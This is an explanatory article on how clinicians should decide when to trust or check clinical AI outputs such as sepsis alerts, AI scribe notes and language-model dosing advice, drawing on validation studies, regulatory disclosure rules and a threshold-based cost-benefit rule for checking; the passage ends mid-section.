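# When clinicians should trust an AI recommendation and when they should check it

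## What do trust and verification mean when the adviser is a clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that takes in patient data, such as a scan, a series of blood results or a recorded conversation, and returns something a doctor, nurse or pharmacist can act on: a mark on an image, a risk score, a draft letter or a dose. They can use the output as it is or first verify it by testing it against other evidence. Hospital staff now receive more of these outputs than they can fully verify, so they have to choose which ones to check. That choice should depend on how reliable the tool is on similar cases and how much harm a mistake would do.

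### The outputs, and what a wrong one can do

Image reading accounts for most of the regulated tools. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, 331 of them in that year. Radiology made up 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025. Lee and Youn note that an authorised device is not necessarily in use. A clinician who disagrees with a tool's reading may harm the patient whether she accepts it or overrides it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who takes a thyroid nodule for a harmless cyst while the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts a false flag, the patient receives unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrides the flag,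 she has to document and justify the decision, and if the tool is right, treatment for a cancer is delayed.

Risk alerts come from software that computes a score from the patient's record and warns staff when the score is high, for instance because the patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary bedside visit and perhaps some antibiotics. Failing to raise an alarm can do more harm, because staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores themselves, outside regulation, so local testing may be the only evidence available.

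Drafted notes and messages come from language models, programs that generate text. An "AI scribe" listens to a consultation and writes the clinic note for the physician to correct and sign. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who tried one for two months in 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts. They found that 18% of the drafts left out something they would have included, and 11.5% contained something invented. Most of the errors were mild, but 5.3% of the drafts had an error that the physician thought could do serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft said that a patient with ankle pain should start aspirin, which was never the plan, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. The physicians were volunteers grading drafts of their own visits,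 so the percentages are rough.

A suggestion about diagnosis or dosing is already close to being an order. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six freely available language models for antibiotic doses in three invented patients with failing kidneys. The models scored an average of 63% for agreement with the investigators' own reading of the literature, with the worst at 28% and the best at 94%. When one investigator asked the same model the same question three times, the suggested daily dose could vary by as much as 1000%. The models dated from summer 2025, and later ones may well do better.

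One product can do several of these jobs. Suppose a hospital's assistant drafts letters to patients after clinic visits, suggests routine doses (such as a common antibiotic for an adult with healthy kidneys), and suggests doses of insulin and of anticoagulants, the drugs that keep blood from clotting. It presents all three on the same screen and in the same confident tone, but mistakes in them differ in how much harm they can do. A clumsy letter usually leads only to a phone call, unless it tells the patient to stop the wrong tablet. A routine dose that is slightly off often does little harm. But too much insulin can leave a patient unconscious within hours. Too much anticoagulant can cause a fatal bleed, and too little can let a clot form.

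### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on a recommendation, whatever one thinks of it. Trust is the willingness to rely on a tool for a given task with little checking, because one expects it to be right. Either often occurs without the other. A doctor at the end of a night shift may send the assistant's letter without much faith in it, because eleven more are waiting. A pharmacist may be quite sure that the assistant gets heparin doses right and still calculate the dose by hand, because the hospital requires it.

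The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and is still used by people working on clinical AI. It describes a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. (Strictly, a "willingness" is closer to an intention than to an attitude, but the difference is slight for someone deciding how much to check. Philosophers have stricter accounts of trust still.) Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether trust leads to reliance. A hospital that sees its staff accept nearly every suggestion therefore learns something about how much they rely on the AI, but little about whether they trust it.

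Lee and See also asked when trust is appropriate, and offered three measures.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and it leads people to use the machine where they should not. For example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system failed and the crew did not step in. Distrust is trust that falls short of the machine's capability, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

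*Resolution* is how precisely differences in trust reflect differences in performance. A clinician has poor resolution if she is as comfortable with a tool that errs one time in five as with one that almost never errs.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system and a particular moment. Functional specificity means trusting each function on its own record, so the hospital assistant's good letters are no reason to trust its insulin doses. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust when the system's capability changes, such as after a software update or when a patient's kidneys begin to fail and dosing is no longer routine.

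A doctor's trust in an AI assistant can be well calibrated overall but wrong for particular tasks. If the assistant is excellent at writing letters and mediocre at advising on insulin, a doctor whose trust matches its average performance will trust it too little with letters and too much with insulin. The remedy is domain-specific trust, judged separately for each task, patient group and setting.

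### Two ways to get reliance wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, or to miss problems the automation did not flag. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), which tested for this bias in medical students using a simulated prescribing system, separates two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user follows a wrong recommendation, for example by withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. In an error of omission, the user overlooks a real problem because no alert appeared. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and some patients received anticoagulants they did not need.

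Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. A doctor who dismisses a true sepsis alert because the last nine were false has under-relied on it, even though the mistake is understandable.

People can reject correct AI output or accept incorrect output, so one number cannot describe how well they do. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), which discusses lawyers who use AI, gives two rates for any tool and task: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A clinician who accepts everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

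### Forms of verification, from weakest to strongest

The minimum check is a plausibility glance, in which the reader asks whether the output looks odd given her general knowledge. This catches absurdities like one in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), where a clinic reports that its AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch for "plant care". The same scribe wrote that a heart patient should continue chemotherapy, when the patient had only described a history of cancer. A quick reader might well miss that error because it reads like normal medicine.

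Checking the cited source takes longer and catches more. A few of the AI-cited references in the kidney-dosing study did not exist, which anyone who looked them up would have discovered. But a real source does not guarantee a right answer. Every source Perplexity cited in that study was genuine and suited to the patient's age and condition, yet the doses it recommended scored only 69% for agreement with the literature. The tool also picks the sources, so a reader who checks only those sees only the evidence it selected.

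Checking the patient's record means opening the chart itself, not the AI's summary of it, to find the current weight, kidney function, allergies and last dose. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe a breathless patient whose AI-written history is fluent but omits a recent change of medication. Rereading the summary would not reveal that change. Advice about insulin can have a similar gap. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, found that language models answering parents' questions sometimes advised insulin with no clear warning to allow for earlier insulin still active in the body. On a ward, the clinician can check the medication chart for earlier doses. A standard drug reference that the clinician opens herself offers a similar check, and Lyell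 and colleagues built one into their prescribing system for this purpose.

An even stronger check is for the doctor to form her own judgement before seeing the output, for example by settling on an insulin dose and then looking at the assistant's. The order matters because seeing a suggestion first anchors her judgement. Pan and colleagues warn that a physician may start from the AI's explanation and spend her effort testing it, when she should be asking what else could be wrong.

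The strongest form of verification is a second reader, another clinician who also reviews the case. But if both clinicians start from the AI's draft, it anchors them both, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

A check is independent if its evidence would look the same even if the AI were wrong. The patient's chart and a judgement formed before seeing the AI's output are independent in this sense, but the AI's own explanation is not. Hambrick and colleagues asked each model how it had reached its dose, and one model worked through credible equations for a toddler's antibiotic before recommending at most half the amount that the literature supports. They suggest that such an appearance of rigour may be more dangerous than no answer. Glancing at the output to see whether it is plausible is only partly independent, because the clinician draws on her own knowledge but the output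 has already directed her attention.

Independence matters most when checking for what an output leaves out. Williams points out that anyone can check a false citation on the page, but the only way to find a missing one is to redo the work. In medicine, the chart will supply some of what is missing, but somebody has to think, unprompted, of a diagnosis the tool never listed.

People can check advice against the right information and still miss an error. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people opened all the information they needed but still followed the wrong advice, which researchers call "looking but not seeing".

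### How researchers measure checking

Verification intensity is how much checking an output gets. Researchers have measured it in several ways, none of them very satisfactory. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, who were members of the public rather than clinicians. It measured whether people check at all separately from how many sources they consult when they do, but both measures were self-reported. Experiments on automation can observe behaviour directly by recording how much of the relevant information each person opens.

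The usual measure of how carefully clinicians check drafted text is how much they edit it. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the scribe's words and left 14.9% of the notes for which the vendor had data entirely unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. But edit counts don't show how carefully a physician read a note. The physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they formally rated, so an unedited note may just as well be a good draft that somebody read with care.

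### Why nobody can check everything

According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. The obvious policy is to tell clinicians to verify every output in full, but this has two difficulties.

Checking takes time, and hospitals buy these tools largely to save it. A doctor who works out every dose from scratch and then reads the assistant's answer spends longer than one working without the assistant. Even much lighter checking can use up the time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in real-world pilots had to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, and that objective time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Some decisions also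 leave no time for checking. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software accepts that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently when the decision is time-critical, but does not settle which decisions count as time-critical.

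The other difficulty is attention. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a "vigilance decrement": when a tool rarely errs, the people watching it grow less watchful and miss the few errors it makes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) adds that people are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has been generally reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when their shift is nearly over. These conditions are common when a good tool is used on an ordinary ward. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) therefore treats human watchfulness as an unreliable safeguard and looks for ways to support it through design. Telling clinicians to be more careful will do little. A doctor who has approved two hundred sound suggestions from the hospital's AI assistant will find it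 hard to notice a bad one, and if the rule is to check everything equally, the doctor is likely to check an insulin dose as hastily as a letter.

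## How can staff tell whether a case lies within a tool's validated domain?

Clinicians who cannot carefully check every output need to know where a tool has been shown to work. A tool's validated domain consists of the tasks, patients, sites, inputs and software version for which someone has tested its performance and found it adequate. A case lies within this domain only if it matches on all of these. A sepsis score that works well in adults but has not been tested in children is not validated for a six-year-old, even if the case matches in every other respect.

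Official approval does not establish that a case lies within a tool's validated domain. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, cites an analysis of FDA-cleared AI devices, most of which were cleared on past data from a single site, with limited information about the patients or how the device might fail.

### Five ways a case can fall outside

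A tool's task is what it predicts, which staff can mistake for something else. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future healthcare costs, which the health systems treated as a measure of need. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm failed to select many who needed help. Staff can spot this problem by checking whether the outcome named in the tool's documents matches the decision they are using it for.

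The patient may also belong to a group that the developers hardly studied. For example, skin-disease tools trained mostly on light skin do worse on dark skin. Staff can usually spot this problem because it depends on facts about the patient, such as pregnancy, very old age or failing kidneys. Anything that would make a doctor hesitate to apply a drug trial's results to this patient is also a reason to hesitate over the tool.

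Site and equipment matter because training data reflect local patients, machines and practices. A model built on patients at a referral hospital may give the wrong probabilities in general practice, where far fewer people are seriously ill. Warning signs that staff might notice include a scan from another hospital's machine, a change of laboratory analyser, or alerts that fire much more often than the supplier said they would.

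A good tool can give a bad recommendation when its input is poor, such as a blurred image, missing blood results or a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, miss dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients, according to research that Abdelqader and colleagues cite. The error carries over to any model that uses the reading. A clinician can suspect bad input when it disagrees with another measurement or with the patient's condition.

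Finally, a test result applies to one software version at one time. An update can change the tool, and even an unchanged tool can go out of date as patients and medical practice change. Abdelqader and colleagues note that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic performed unpredictably once it began, and that hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the tools they deploy. Staff can notice a sudden jump or drop in the number of alerts, which is a clue that the tool or the conditions it works in have changed. The version number and the date of the last test are better evidence, but few clinicians can find either from the ward, so the hospital has to track them.

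### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a tool that performed worse than expected outside its developer's own tests is a sepsis score from Epic, an electronic health records company. Epic released the score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

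The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Epic model scored 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

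Some of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. So the model was tested on a different task as well as at a different hospital. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

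Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the new model is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it over 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, starting as soon as each system switched it on. To compare the sites fairly, they calculated the score threshold at which the model would catch 60% of each site's sepsis cases.

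| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the independent results were about the same as or better than the AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from Epic's own tests. The old version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But all four health systems had tuned the new model to their own records before using it, so the study doesn't show how it would perform without tuning. The results may also be inflated, because the researchers defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. They found that sepsis rates had not changed since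 the switch, which makes this less worrying.

The differences between sites are the more useful finding for ward staff. If Michigan and Emory each set their alarms to catch 60% of sepsis cases, a patient who scores 25 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The model did best where most cases began in the emergency department, so Wong, Currey and colleagues also suspect that it is better at detecting sepsis present on arrival than sepsis that develops during a stay. If they are right, the absence of an alert is less reassuring on day six than on arrival.

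Even where the model did well, about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff can use validation results to estimate how often to expect an error and decide how much to check, but any individual alert may still be false.

All this applies only to hospitals with the new version. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. A nurse who has read that the Epic model is now much better needs to find out which version her hospital uses.

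### Local validation and how much evidence it needs

Wong, Currey and colleagues conclude that every hospital should test the model on its own patients. The usual way to do this is to run the tool silently for a while, so that it produces scores that nobody treating the patients can see. Somebody then establishes, without looking at the scores, which patients really had the condition, and compares the two. The hospital picks its alarm threshold from the results, looks separately at the groups it worries about, and repeats the exercise after an update. Silence matters because once staff start acting on the alerts, the alerts influence the very records that the hospital would use to judge them. (The four health systems could not test the new model this way, as they already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care.)

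For a tool that looks for a disease, this requires enough patients who have the disease. If 2.2% of encounters involve sepsis, as at MetroHealth, 1,000 encounters contain about 22 cases. If the model catches 60% of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Estimating that rate to within five percentage points takes about 370 sepsis cases, or almost 17,000 encounters. At Oregon's higher sepsis rate, about 5,200 encounters would be enough.

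For outputs that are simply right or wrong, such as a drafted dose, there is an easier calculation. Suppose a pharmacist checks *n* of the hospital assistant's doses, picked at random, and finds no errors at all. That does not show that the error rate is zero, because she may have been lucky. If the true error rate is *p*, each dose has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, and the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, a clean run rules out any error rate that would produce such a run less than one time in twenty. The highest rate she cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

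(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, a tool that makes no errors in 300 checks could still have an error rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. A single error in those 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks without an error. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the output. On a ward that gives fifty insulin doses a day, it would mean a wrong dose every other day on average.

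The rule holds only if the checker spots every error, and people often miss some. If she notices only half, the true error rate is twice the rate she can detect, so the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Her 300 clean checks then exclude only rates above about 2%. A doctor who has approved 200 suggestions without incident has even weaker evidence. If she had checked each one properly, the rule would still allow an error rate of up to 1.5%. But a doctor can approve a suggestion without checking it, so some of the 200 may have been wrong without anyone finding out.

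A clean record is also weak evidence about rare cases, because it contains so few of them. Suppose 3,000 checked doses were all correct, and 1% of them were for patients on dialysis. The overall error rate is then probably below 0.1%, but with only 30 dialysis patients in the record, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their error rate at about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 dialysis patients, and a random sample would need about 30,000 doses to include that many. It makes more sense to seek out dialysis patients and check their doses. Evidence doesn't carry over between functions either, so thousands of good letters may reassure the doctor but add nothing to the count for insulin.

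Small hospitals will struggle to collect these numbers. They can pool results with hospitals that really are similar, and add to the count through spot audits after deployment. Until the count is high enough, a rare kind of case is best described as "untested here", even if no one has found an error by the tool on such a case.

### Documents that describe the domain

An intended-use statement is the supplier's account of what a tool is for and which patients it suits. A model card also describes how the developers built and tested the tool. In a letter about the US rules, the California Attorney General (2026) compares model cards to nutrition labels. Duke University's health innovation institute, DIHI, wrote an early model card, a "Model Facts" label, for its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch. DIHI's *'Model Facts' v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* offers an updated version that anyone may adapt,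 so a hospital that builds its own risk score can reasonably be expected to write a card.

From January 2025, US federal rules required developers to disclose this sort of information in a list of "source attributes" for decision-support tools. The rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for electronic health records. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, the professional association for health records staff, lists 31 attributes for predictive tools and 13 for tools based on published evidence.

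Several of the attributes in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describe the validated domain. They include the tool's intended use, its intended patients and users, and whether it should inform, augment or replace a clinical decision. Another is "cautioned out-of-scope use", meaning the tasks, situations or patient groups for which the developer advises against relying on the tool. A clinician who is unsure whether a case lies within the domain should read that entry first. Other attributes cover external validation and measured performance.

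The duty covered only predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of a certified product, according to ONC's guidance. A score that a hospital built itself came with no such list unless the hospital wrote one. Clinicians also had to know that the lists existed. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC urged them to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and suppliers.

Few seem to have done so, and the duty is now ending. ONC published a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that from 28 December 2026 the rule will remove the source-attribute requirements and a requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. The duties formally stand until then. Afterwards hospitals will depend on their contracts,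 on FDA rules where those apply, and on the supplier's goodwill.

ONC justified the change by saying developers had told it that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. When it first proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. This reasoning is fair for busy doctors and nurses, who will not read 31 entries before deciding on a dose, but less convincing for the people who choose tools and set the rules for using them, since they have more time to read and cannot easily get the information elsewhere. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians raised a similar objection, saying the change would leave them to vet AI themselves. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule. In the meantime, a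 hospital can still require the old list of disclosures in its purchase contracts.

### Trust as a set of testable promises

A tool's documentation describes what it could do in testing. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes turning that description into promises specific enough for a hospital to check whether the supplier has kept them. He distinguishes confidence based on an explanation that makes sense to a clinician from confidence based on evidence that the tool works, and argues that hospitals should rely on the evidence when deploying a tool. The "contract" is a professional understanding and does not determine legal liability.

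The first of three promises, *reliability*, is that the tool's probabilities should match what happens, so that about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk have the problem. Under the second, *scope and equity*, the supplier commits to saying whom the tool is for and showing that it works for the different groups among them. The third, *shift and uncertainty*, is that the tool should become less certain as its inputs depart from its training data, and should refer the case to a human when it is too uncertain.

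For each promise, the supplier provides at least a model card and the relevant figures, such as accuracy for each patient group or the share of cases in which the tool declined to answer. The hospital's governance team and its clinical safety officer verify this evidence once a year, and again whenever the software or the mix of patients changes. A promise is broken if the figures differ materially from those at deployment. The hospital must then act, for instance by having the tool recalibrated, removing a patient group from its stated scope, or suspending it.

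This is a good way to keep a validated domain up to date, because somebody has to recheck the tool on a set date and knows in advance how to respond to poor results. Its weak point is the word "materially", because Kelly accepts that many of the measures have no agreed threshold and leaves the choice to each hospital, which could set it so loosely that nothing ever counts as a breach. Small numbers also make a decline hard to detect. If a tool's error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a hospital would need to check about a thousand outputs to have a good chance of noticing. For a small group of patients that could take years, and Kelly concedes that some subgroups will be too small to analyse.

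### Can the tool itself give warning?

Kelly's third promise would save clinicians a great deal of effort if suppliers could keep it. The simplest warning is a confidence score, but the score often measures only which of the program's categories fits a case best, not whether the case lies within the validated domain. A program that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal" has to divide 100% between the two. If an X-ray shows a disease that was not in the training data, the program may still put 95% on "normal" because the image looks more like its normal examples than its pneumonia ones. Testing can establish that the scores are accurate inside the validated domain, but that doesn't ensure they are accurate outside it, where a warning would be most valuable.

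An out-of-domain detector is meant to flag cases outside a tool's validated domain. It measures how much an input differs from the training data, or how uncertain the model is, and flags the case if the result exceeds a set limit. Kelly illustrates this with PrISM, a prototype he developed using data on 1,068 patients to screen people referred to Denmark's national online mental health service. He suggests that the tool could give no recommendation for any case more uncertain than 95% of those in its validation set, and that the hospital would monitor how often this happens.

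A detector for out-of-domain cases may be designed to flag about 5% of ordinary cases. Suppose one case in a hundred is outside the domain and the detector catches eight out of ten of these. Among 1,000 cases, it will flag 8 of the 10 that are outside and about 50 that are not. Most flags will therefore be false, and staff who assume that every unflagged case is inside the domain will be wrong about the two it missed. The overall rate of flags is probably more useful than any single flag. If the rate climbs from 5% to 12%, the patients or the data have changed, and the hospital should find out why.

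The evidence from PrISM is thin. When Kelly added errors to the data, the model's measured uncertainty rose, as he had hoped, but its accuracy stayed about the same. This shows that the measure responds to noisy data, but not that it identifies the cases the tool gets wrong. Kelly plotted the negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gave to the true answer, so staff cannot calculate it for a new patient whose true answer is unknown. A live system would need another measure, such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, which Kelly also lists.

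A cruder method is to write the limits down as fixed rules. Epic found that its sepsis model's scores were erratic in the first hour of a visit if no blood count was available, and it recommends excluding those scores. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and found that it left between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis, depending on the site, with no usable score before the sepsis began. The rule is sensible, and a nurse can easily apply it by checking whether the blood count is back. But it leaves some of the sickest patients without the tool's help when they arrive, and staff must not mistake a missing score for a low one.

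### General-purpose language models

Language models make it harder to tell whether a case lies within the validated domain, because they will answer nearly any question and their answers all read equally well. A sepsis model has a list of inputs and one kind of output, whereas the hospital's assistant will suggest an insulin dose for a child even if nobody has tested the assistant on children. Evidence about one model also does not carry over to another, since scores varied widely between models in the kidney-dosing study.

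A hospital can still give such a tool a validated domain, but it has to draw the boundary itself. It could choose a few tasks, such as letters after clinic visits and common antibiotics for adults with healthy kidneys, and test the assistant on the hospital's own past cases, adding extra cases from the patient groups the hospital sees least. It should record the version it tested, and test again when the supplier changes the underlying model. Answers on any other task count as untested. If possible, the software should mark those answers or refuse to give them, because a doctor at the bedside cannot tell from the wording whether an answer falls within the tested tasks.

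Abdelqader and colleagues suggest treating generative AI as "an assistant, not an authority". They consider its use most defensible for lower-risk language work, such as simplifying medical instructions, and want a human to review even that. This is reasonable advice for a hospital that has done no testing. It is probably too cautious for one that has tested a narrow task thoroughly, and too permissive if taken to mean that all summaries are safe.

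If the hospital has not defined which cases the tool is validated for, a clinician can ask whether anyone has tested the assistant on this sort of question, and assume that nobody has if she cannot find out. She can also ask the assistant the same question again in a new conversation. If the answers disagree, as they sometimes did in the kidney-dosing study, she should stop and use a drug reference. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

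She can also ask the model how sure it is. Kelly cites emerging evidence that language models can be queried about their own reliability, but he leaves their use in his framework for the future. A hospital that wants to rely on these statements should test them like any other output, by collecting answers the model labelled certain and counting how many were right. By the rule of three, 300 such answers with no mistakes would still be compatible with an error rate of 1%, and that limit would apply only to the kinds of question tested.

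## How much checking time does a recommendation deserve?

A clinician who knows that an AI assistant gets about 2% of its doses wrong still has to decide whether to check a particular dose. Doctors make a similar choice when deciding whether to order a diagnostic test, and they have had a method for it since 1980.

### From ordering a test to checking a recommendation

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who suspects a disease, has a treatment for it, and could first order a test that may be wrong or risky. They derived two probabilities of disease at which the best action changes. Below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the "test-treatment" threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should order the test and base treatment on the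 result. Both thresholds depend on the test's accuracy and risks and on the treatment's benefits and harms.

In a simple case such as a sepsis alert, the sensible check is to examine the patient. Staff who ignored the alerts from Epic's second sepsis model would miss patients who did have sepsis, but if they gave antibiotics to everyone it flagged, they would treat three to seven people needlessly for each one who needed treatment, depending on the hospital.

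The same reasoning works for any AI output if we treat an error in the output as the disease, checking the output as the test, and replacing it with one's own answer as the treatment. Below the lower threshold, errors are so rare or harmless that the clinician should use the output as it is. Above the upper threshold, the tool is wrong so often that she should ignore it and work out the answer herself.

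### When a check is worth making

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *H*

On the left, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *L* is the harm avoided by catching it. They multiply because a check helps only if the output is wrong and the clinician catches the error.

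On the right, *c* is the burden of the check, mostly the clinician's time. It has to be in the same units as the harm because each minute spent checking is taken from another patient. The remaining term covers wrong overrides. The output is correct with probability 1 − *p*, *f* is the chance that checking a correct output leads the clinician to replace it with something wrong, and *H* is the resulting harm.

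Solving for *p* gives the error rate above which checking pays:

*p* > (*c* + *f* · *H*) / (*d* · *L* + *f* · *H*)

When *c*, the burden of checking, is zero, this is the testing threshold that Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives for a harmless diagnostic test. The chance of catching an error corresponds to the test's sensitivity, and the chance of a wrong override to its false-positive rate.

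This example uses invented numbers to apply the rule to the hospital assistant that drafts letters and suggests doses. A typical mistake does 1 unit of harm in a letter, 10 in a routine dose, and 100 in an insulin or anticoagulant dose, whether it comes from the assistant or from a wrong override. The assistant gets 2% of each kind of output wrong. A check catches 80% of errors, makes one in 500 correct outputs wrong, and takes time equivalent to 0.1 units of harm.

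| Output | Expected benefit of a check | Expected cost of a check | Error rate above which a check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 0.016 | 0.10 | 13% |
| Routine dose | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.5% |
| Insulin or anticoagulant dose | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.4% |

At a 2% error rate, the clinician should check both kinds of dose and send the letters unchecked. Checking routine doses is barely worth the time, and it wouldn't be if the tool were slightly more accurate or the check slightly slower.

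The last column also shows how much evidence hospital staff need before they can stop checking a kind of output. By the rule of three, and allowing for the fifth of errors that the check misses, they would have to check about 1,000 insulin and anticoagulant doses without finding an error to rule out an error rate above 0.4%. Routine doses would need about 250 checks and letters about 30, because the error rates to rule out are higher. These counts apply only to patients like those in the sample. For anyone else, *p* is unknown and the clinician should assume it is high.

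The kind of check matters as much as the kind of output. If a doctor checks an insulin dose only by rereading the assistant's explanation, *d* is close to zero, and she gains almost nothing from the check, no matter how dangerous the drug is.

Even a check that takes no time can do harm if the checker overrides correct recommendations. With the numbers above, checking insulin doses stops being worthwhile once the checker wrongly changes more than about 1.5% of the correct ones. A careful expert may stay well below that rate, but a tired junior doctor second-guessing a good tool may not.

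Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the threshold method leads doctors to test too little, because it treats a test as either positive or negative, with fixed accuracy, whereas many tests give a result on a scale. A doctor can count a borderline result as positive when the disease is likely and as negative when it is not, so the test is more useful than the fixed figures imply. Something similar probably holds for checking. A pharmacist who finds a dose slightly high can let it pass if the tool is reliable on such patients and query it if the tool is not. If so, a hospital that puts fixed values of *d* and *f* into the rule will check slightly too little, so it should lean towards checking in close cases.

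### Dividing two hours among 200 outputs

A clinician who knows what their time is worth can use the threshold to decide whether to check a single output. But on a working day they have a fixed amount of time and have to divide it among outputs.

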